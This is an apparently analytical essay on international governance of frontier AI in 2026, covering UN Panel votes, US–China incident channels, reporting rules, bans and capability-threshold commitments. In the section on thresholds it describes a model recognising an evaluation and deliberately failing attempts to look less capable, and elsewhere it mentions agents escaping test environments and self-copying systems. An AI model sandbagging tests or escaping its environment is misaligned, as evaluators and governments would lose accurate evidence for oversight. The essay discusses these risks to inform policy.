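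Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This principle puts the burden of proof on developers. Tobacco executives never volunteered to accept that burden. But the principle does little to limit OpenAI if the company itself decides whether the evidence about its systems is strong.

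States can use alarm about AI against their rivals. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown in AI development in an essay that also argued that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the more useful question of what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

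Amodei has acknowledged this tension, according to the Observer. He wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, including his own, which would require Anthropic to give up some secrecy and control. He also wants chip restrictions, which require Anthropic to give up very little and hold back its Chinese competitors. His support for evaluators is therefore better evidence that he is sincere. He may well be sincere about chip restrictions too, but a Chinese official has no good way to tell.

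The bootleggers' profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. Those who play down the risks of AI, including investors, chipmakers and governments that expect to win the AI race, also have interests at stake. Donald Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What governments say they want

In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the UN Panel and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Few of the objections were about scientific evidence. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian expert, and the American objections were about power. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote, so there was less enthusiasm for the panel than the 117-to-2 ratio suggests.

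The United States voted against the Panel, the body that would collect the evidence. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the U.S. government, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that her government would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection of members was not transparent, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). A government that wanted to delay rules by asking for more science would have had good reason to support the Panel, since it could then wait for the Panel's reports.

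Later American statements are consistent with this. In New Delhi that February, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, 2026). In September he told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with "new global governance structures" (dpa-AFX, *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). He wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). The American government therefore accepts that AI has dangers but denies that international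 bodies should govern them.

| | UN Panel | International rules | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes it | Rejects global governance | Sovereignty and keeping its lead |
| China | Supports it | Wants a global system based on consensus | Technological monopoly and containment |
| Group of 77 | Supports it | Wants comprehensive frameworks | Access to technology, money and skills |
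| European Union | Supports it | Wants cooperation centered on the UN | Independence and speed of the science |

China voted for the UN Panel. In September its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global governance system with technical standards and emergency measures "as soon as possible", according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He also accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to preserve their technological lead. Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua University, treated uncertainty about AI's harms as a reason for dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

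China's government has been less receptive to American calls to slow down. Asked about Amodei's essay, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and did not ask for more evidence. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported this as a rejection of slower development. That is a fair reading, but the essay also proposed restrictions on China, so we can't tell from the reply how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

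The Group of 77 (2026), the UN's main bloc of developing countries, spoke jointly with China at the February vote. It asked for impartial science and stressed the "urgent need for comprehensive international frameworks", without suggesting that the frameworks should wait for the science. It also asked for help with skills, affordable financing and technology transfer. Like the United States, it appealed to national sovereignty, but drew the opposite conclusion. International rules reduce the freedom of action of a country with the leading AI companies, but may give a country without any a say over systems it would otherwise just have to buy.

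In June the Group of 77 asked whether the UN Panel's report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", which the Panel may not make. India, a member of the group, endorsed its statement but wanted the Panel to stay "firmly anchored" in its agreed mandate (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

The EU wanted faster scientific reporting. At the same meeting, its delegate said that AI capabilities were changing too quickly for annual reports to keep up, and suggested nine topics for shorter briefs, including cybersecurity, children and the labor market. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) also includes questions about Panel members' ties to technology companies, how the report would show scientific disagreements, and how the Panel could, without exceeding its mandate, tell governments that its findings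 called for a response. The EU already had its AI Act, so its interest in better evidence was not a reason to delay rules at home.

Governments also accuse each other of delay. In November 2026 a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said the Western countries voting against it were trying to postpone important decisions. But he also said that Western delegates mostly resisted the passages on sharing technology. A country that votes against a text because it objects to the contents isn't stalling, whether or not its objections are right.

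### How to recognize a sincere request

Commitments are easier to observe than motives. A government or company that sincerely wants evidence before accepting a rule should be able to say what evidence would be enough, and should be willing to help pay for it, give researchers access to it and set a date for a decision.

Transformer proposed a version of the first test in 2024, saying that people committed to evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers for action. One example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, partly meets this test. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risks compared with existing computer systems. He identifies the right thing to measure, but doesn't say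 how large the added risk would have to be, or how certain the measurement, to justify changing the rules.

Spending on research is, by itself, a weak test of whether a government or company is sincere when it calls for more evidence. The tobacco companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research over several decades, much of it through a council they controlled. Funding is a better sign of sincerity if the funder has no say over which questions the researchers ask or whether they publish the answers.

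Access is probably the hardest test to fake, because an AI company that opens its records might reveal something that leads to a rule against it. In the earlier calculation, outsiders who could see all the test results would learn that 20% of tests found a serious problem, instead of 8%. A company that says there is little evidence of danger while keeping evaluators away from its models is asking the public to rely on a shortage of evidence that it helps create. It may have legitimate secrets to protect, but it could let evaluators see them in confidence.

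A deadline matters because there is always another study to do. American research on detecting nuclear tests was generously funded and largely successful, but no deadline obliged governments to act on it, and underground testing continued for decades. António Guterres has tried to set a deadline for AI. In February 2026 he said that policy "cannot be built on guesswork", and in November he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He can't enforce that deadline, but others can now ask governments that want more time how much they need and what they would use it for.

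Newsom does fairly well on these tests. He didn't say in advance what finding would change his mind, but he appointed experts, got their report within nine months and signed a law three months later. The tests are less fair to a small country that has little money for research and no AI companies to open to scrutiny, though it can still say what it needs to know and by when.

People who warn about AI risk should also be able to say what evidence would make them less worried, and whether they would accept the proposed rule if it slowed their own company or country as much as its rivals. Amodei's proposal for evaluators does better on the second point than his proposal for chip controls.

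The tests reveal little about the American position at the UN, because the United States never said that more evidence would change it. A better report from the UN Panel would not resolve the stated American objection. An agreement that left enforcement to national governments would at least address it.

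## What can governments agree on before the science is settled?

Governments can agree on many useful measures that do not depend on the disputed questions. This table sorts the main proposals roughly by how much scientific agreement they need.

| Measure | What experts must agree on | Closest real example |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency contact | Roughly what a serious incident looks like | US–China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |
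| Evidence-seeking policy | What information would be useful | Reporting duties in the EU's AI Act |
| Ban on a particular use | How to recognize the use | US–China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 |
| Conditional commitment | Which test reveals a dangerous ability | Companies' promises at the Seoul summit, 2024 |
| Immediate limit on development | How likely and how severe the harm is | No international example |

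### A phone line between rivals

An AI agent that breaks into a foreign power grid could look like a military attack. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A direct line between the two governments would at least give them a way to try.

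China and the United States held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they included an AI dialogue in their trade consultations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. But Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

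On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described a slightly more ambitious plan. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the countries to exchange best practices, besides the alert channel, for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods would also help scientific assessment, because governments that test models the same way can compare results.

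Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ:

- Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
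- Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Global Times article does not mention this.

Reports from the summit do not describe a working incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought AI safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that the Chinese saw infighting in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

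The main objection to the channel is that it may lack substance. The investor Stephen Wu asked who would staff each end of the line and whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Governments have handled a similar problem in public health without defining every case. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of an event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

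1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Could it spread to other countries?
4. Might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it?

The country then has 24 hours to report. Under a version for AI, countries could assess whether a system acted outside its permissions, reached computers abroad, escaped its operators' control, or did something another government might mistake for an attack. Experts who disagree about superintelligence could still answer these questions.

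The other worry is that a call will go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact may reduce this risk, because officials get to know each other before an emergency. The two militaries already have such contacts, including a working group on crisis communication that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Even then, Beijing could refuse to answer in a crisis.

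A government also can't warn anyone about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took five days after Hugging Face's disclosure to confirm that its models were responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, an American official answering the phone on the first day could honestly have said only that he didn't know who was responsible.

### Rules that produce evidence

Evidence-seeking policy addresses this gap by requiring developers to collect and share information. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen goals of this kind. They also compared the laws of Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2025. The last column shows how many of the seven had each measure fully in place, excluding partial and proposed measures.

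| Goal | What it involves | In full, of seven |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance institutes | Governments study risks and test systems | 5 |
| Model registration | Developers tell the government which advanced systems exist | 3 |
| Basic information | They document a model's scale and intended uses | 1 |
| Internal risk assessments | They assess their own systems and report the results | 3 |
| Independent risk assessments | An outside party assesses the system and reports | 0 |
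| Risk-reduction plans | Developers explain how they limit risks to society | 1 |
| Monitoring after release | They report on use and effects | 1 |
| Security measures | They describe how they protect their models | 1 |
| Computing power | They document how much they use, and where | 0 |
| Shutdown procedures | They document whether they can shut a system down, and how | 1 |
| Access to documents | The public sees redacted versions and authorities see everything | 0 |
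| Comparison in court | Judges may compare a developer's records with its peers' | 0 |
| Labels on AI content | Watermarks or notices identify AI-generated material | 1 |
| Whistleblower protection | The law forbids retaliation against employees who report violations | 2 |
| Incident reporting | Developers report substantial incidents promptly | 2 |

The EU had nine of the fifteen. Brazil, China and South Korea had three each, though Brazil's count is generous because its bill had passed only the Senate. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had only a government institute. The comparison predates SB 53, in which California adopted incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

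Neither the United States nor China had a full incident-reporting rule in this comparison, so an agreement to alert each other about incidents would have depended mostly on what companies chose to tell their governments.

The measures work better together. Suppose companies report that agents escaped their test environments three times in a year. The escape rate would be 5% if the companies ran 60 such tests, but 0.05% if they ran 6,000. Incident reports cover only the escapes, so governments also need the risk assessments and monitoring reports to learn how many tests ended without trouble, which was the number missing after the Hugging Face attack.

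A rule that produces information can also work with a rough definition. Casper and colleagues point out that if a government uses a crude proxy such as computing power only to decide who must register, mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary paperwork. The government might miss a dangerous small model, but it would have missed that model without the rule too.

The most obvious objection is the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation costs much less than limits on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding steps, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for large companies, but fifteen separate duties could still be too much for a small one, so the threshold for registration matters even if it needn't be exact.

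Critics also fear that reports will lead to lawsuits and then to stricter rules. The paper answers that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers. I think this is right, but a government that opposes international rules whatever the evidence shows still has a reason to resist even the reporting.

Reports might also become less honest. A company that expects its documents to be used in court may write as little as possible. Casper and colleagues want to solve this by making documentation compulsory and letting outsiders scrutinize it, so that a company looks bad if its records are thinner than its competitors'. Aviation also relies partly on confidentiality. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system and gain some protection from penalties. Governments could require reports of serious incidents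 and set up a confidential system for near misses.

### Bans on particular uses

In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used them widely. They did not have to estimate how many soldiers would lose their sight, because they knew what the weapons would do and agreed that no army should have them.

Supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted something similar for AI. Maria Ressa announced the call at the UN in September 2025, backed by more than 200 public figures and 70 organizations. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. The organizers suggested examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

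Governments need much less science to agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons than to ban AI systems from copying themselves. A government can make the first commitment because it decides who has launch authority. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nearly made it in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a developer can't honestly promise that its system will never copy itself unless it knows how to prevent that. A ban on a behavior therefore needs a reliable test for the behavior, so governments would face much of the scientific dispute again.

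If Bessent's account of Shenzhen is accurate, the nuclear commitment would extend to all major military operations. The broader commitment would leave a lot of room for interpretation, because a human who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute would count as "involved", and each government could decide which operations are major. The UN Panel could not have assessed this question first, because the General Assembly excluded military AI from the Panel's mandate.

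The usual objection to such bans is that countries will cheat. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons program after joining. Cheating is a serious problem for a ban on any use of AI that can be kept secret. A ban can still be worthwhile because it gives a country's officials and scientists a reason to refuse to take part in violations or to expose them, and because most countries probably don't want the banned thing enough to cheat. But a ban is a poor substitute for verification when one violation could be catastrophic.

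Neither of the main agreements of autumn 2026 is the one the organizers wanted by the deadline. The Shenzhen commitments involve only two countries and have no public text, while the declaration led by Finland and Norway (discussed below) contains no specific bans. Given Trump's opposition to global regulation, an enforceable agreement that includes the United States looks very unlikely by the end of December. Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also supported the call, now co-chair the UN Panel, which may not recommend that governments adopt the call.

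### Commitments that start at a threshold

Governments that disagree about what AI will be able to do could still choose a capability threshold, which is a measured level of AI ability, and agree in advance on how they will respond if AI reaches it.

Suppose that restricting the release of dangerous models would cost 100 units. One government thinks there is a 5% chance that any model will cross the threshold in the next five years, so a promise to restrict models only if that happens has an expected cost of 5. This government would probably refuse to restrict models today, but might sign the conditional promise because it expects never to have to keep it. Another government puts the chance at 60%, so its expected cost is 60, but it thinks the restriction would prevent much greater harm.

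At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

In a hypothetical agreement, governments might test whether a model can take over a simulated company network without human help, and set the threshold at success in 20% of attempts.

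1. The developer registers a new model and gives outside evaluators access before releasing it.
2. The evaluators run the test 50 times.
3. If the model succeeds at least 10 times, the developer delays the release and its government informs the others within three days.
4. A second team repeats the test within a month.
5. If the second team confirms the result, the developer may release the model only to approved security organisations until it shows that its safeguards block the attacks. Otherwise the restriction ends.

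Suppose the model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts. That is 18%, which is low enough for the developer to release it to everyone. But with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 10% to 31%, so the model may be well over the threshold. With 500 attempts and the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 15% and 22%, and the true rate could still be over the threshold.

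Governments could require the second test whenever the top of the interval is above 20%. Five successes in 50 attempts would then be enough to trigger it. This would cause more false alarms, but that is acceptable if the only immediate consequence is a short delay and another test.

But running more attempts does not fix a flawed test. If the model recognizes the test and deliberately fails half of the attempts it could have completed, a true success rate of 36% will be measured as 18%. Evaluators may also be worse than criminals at drawing out a model's full capabilities. The simulated network may be so much easier than a real one that a model passes without being dangerous.

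Timing creates another problem. If a model's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete half the time) doubles every four months and evaluators test every six months, ability grows about 2.8-fold between tests:

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

Governments should therefore set a warning level at roughly a third of the level they consider dangerous, and it has to be a level that someone can measure. A treaty with a threshold of a 40-hour time horizon would have been useless in May 2026, when METR considered its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

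Conditional commitments still require scientific agreement, but on a narrower question. Experts would have to agree on whether a test is good enough to trigger a delay, which they could do even if they disagreed completely about the probability of human extinction.

The strongest objection is that governments and companies will break such promises when keeping them would put them at a disadvantage. A company whose model has just crossed a threshold probably has the best model in the world, and its government may not want to give up the advantage. Voluntary thresholds are especially easy to change. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

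An agreement between governments would help with this fear of competitors, since every company would face the same threshold, but it would not help much if the United States or China stayed out. Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought that American confidence in its lead made talks easier. A promise made during the talks might not last long if that confidence disappeared.

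### An institution before its rules

Someone would have to run the tests, compare the results and call the governments together. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders issued a declaration asking UN member states to explore creating an international institution for such work. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the declaration (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

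Leaders of 20 countries signed the call for international oversight of AI, which matches the count in Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026). News reports often say 22 countries, but 22 is the number of signatures, which includes two from Finland, by its president and prime minister, and one by Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

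The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They called for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access. They wanted governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise. The proposed institution would set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

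They did not ask anyone to slow down AI development. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the work.

The declaration is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. António Guterres welcomed it, and other leaders can still sign. Aguirre (2026) wrote *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* as a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that leaders made at the UN that week, but said the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

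It makes sense to start an institution before all its rules are ready. The IAEA began work in 1957 but started comprehensive inspections only in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI body could start by bringing governments together after an incident, which needs almost no settled science, and by training evaluators from countries that lack them. It could then set standards as experts agree on tests.

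Verifying an AI agreement would be much harder than verifying a nuclear one, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system is dangerous. They could count chips and monitor large data centers, but they would learn little about what a model can do.

The absence of the United States and China is a more immediate problem, because an institution without them would have few frontier developers to inspect. It could still affect American and Chinese companies that want to sell in Germany, Canada or Singapore if its members made independent evaluation a condition of market access. That would be a much stronger commitment than the one the members' leaders signed in September, and the United States would probably treat it as a trade barrier.

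### Can provisional rules stay provisional?

People who fear premature rules have good reason to ask whether a "provisional" rule will stay provisional. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them wanted it to continue, but the example shows that governments can later remove a time limit.

A time limit can also end a useful agreement. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, so it expired in February 2026.

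International negotiations often require near-unanimity, so it matters what happens to a rule when governments can't agree. Under a review clause, governments meet on a fixed date to reconsider the rule, but it continues unless they agree to change it. Under an expiry clause, the rule ends unless they agree to renew it. If one country can block agreement, it can keep a bad rule in force under a review clause or end a good one under an expiry clause.

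A sensible arrangement would probably set different defaults for light and burdensome measures. Incident reporting could continue by default, with yearly reviews, because an imperfect reporting rule does little damage. A restriction on releasing models could expire after two years unless a large majority renewed it, so those who want to keep it would have to make the case. Each default favors one outcome, so governments should choose based on how much harm a mistake would do.

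Governments can also make details easier to change than principles. The Montreal Protocol lets them tighten existing limits without new ratification. Safety rules for ships go further, since most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of member governments object, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. An AI agreement could put the duty to test models in the main text and the tests themselves in an annex that governments amend in the same way. The UN Panel's yearly report could supply the evidence for each revision, although the Panel is not allowed to say what the revision should be.

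Letting countries update an agreement's tests by majority vote would help it keep up with the technology, but governments might not trust this arrangement. Changing a test can turn a permitted model into a restricted one, and the United States is unlikely to let other countries do that to its leading companies. Governments may have to choose between an agreement they can update quickly and one that the leading AI powers will join.

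Negotiating early rules could also take effort away from better assessment. The same small group of specialists would advise the negotiators, design the tests and write the scientific reports. Small countries may have only one or two diplomats who follow AI. Companies might spend their testing budgets on whatever an early treaty required, even after researchers had found better methods.

This objection is fair against negotiating a detailed treaty on everything at once, but much weaker against incident reporting or access for evaluators, because both give assessors evidence they currently lack. A duty to report within a few days would have taken some time to negotiate, but it could have saved the UN Panel's experts about a month of waiting for a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack.
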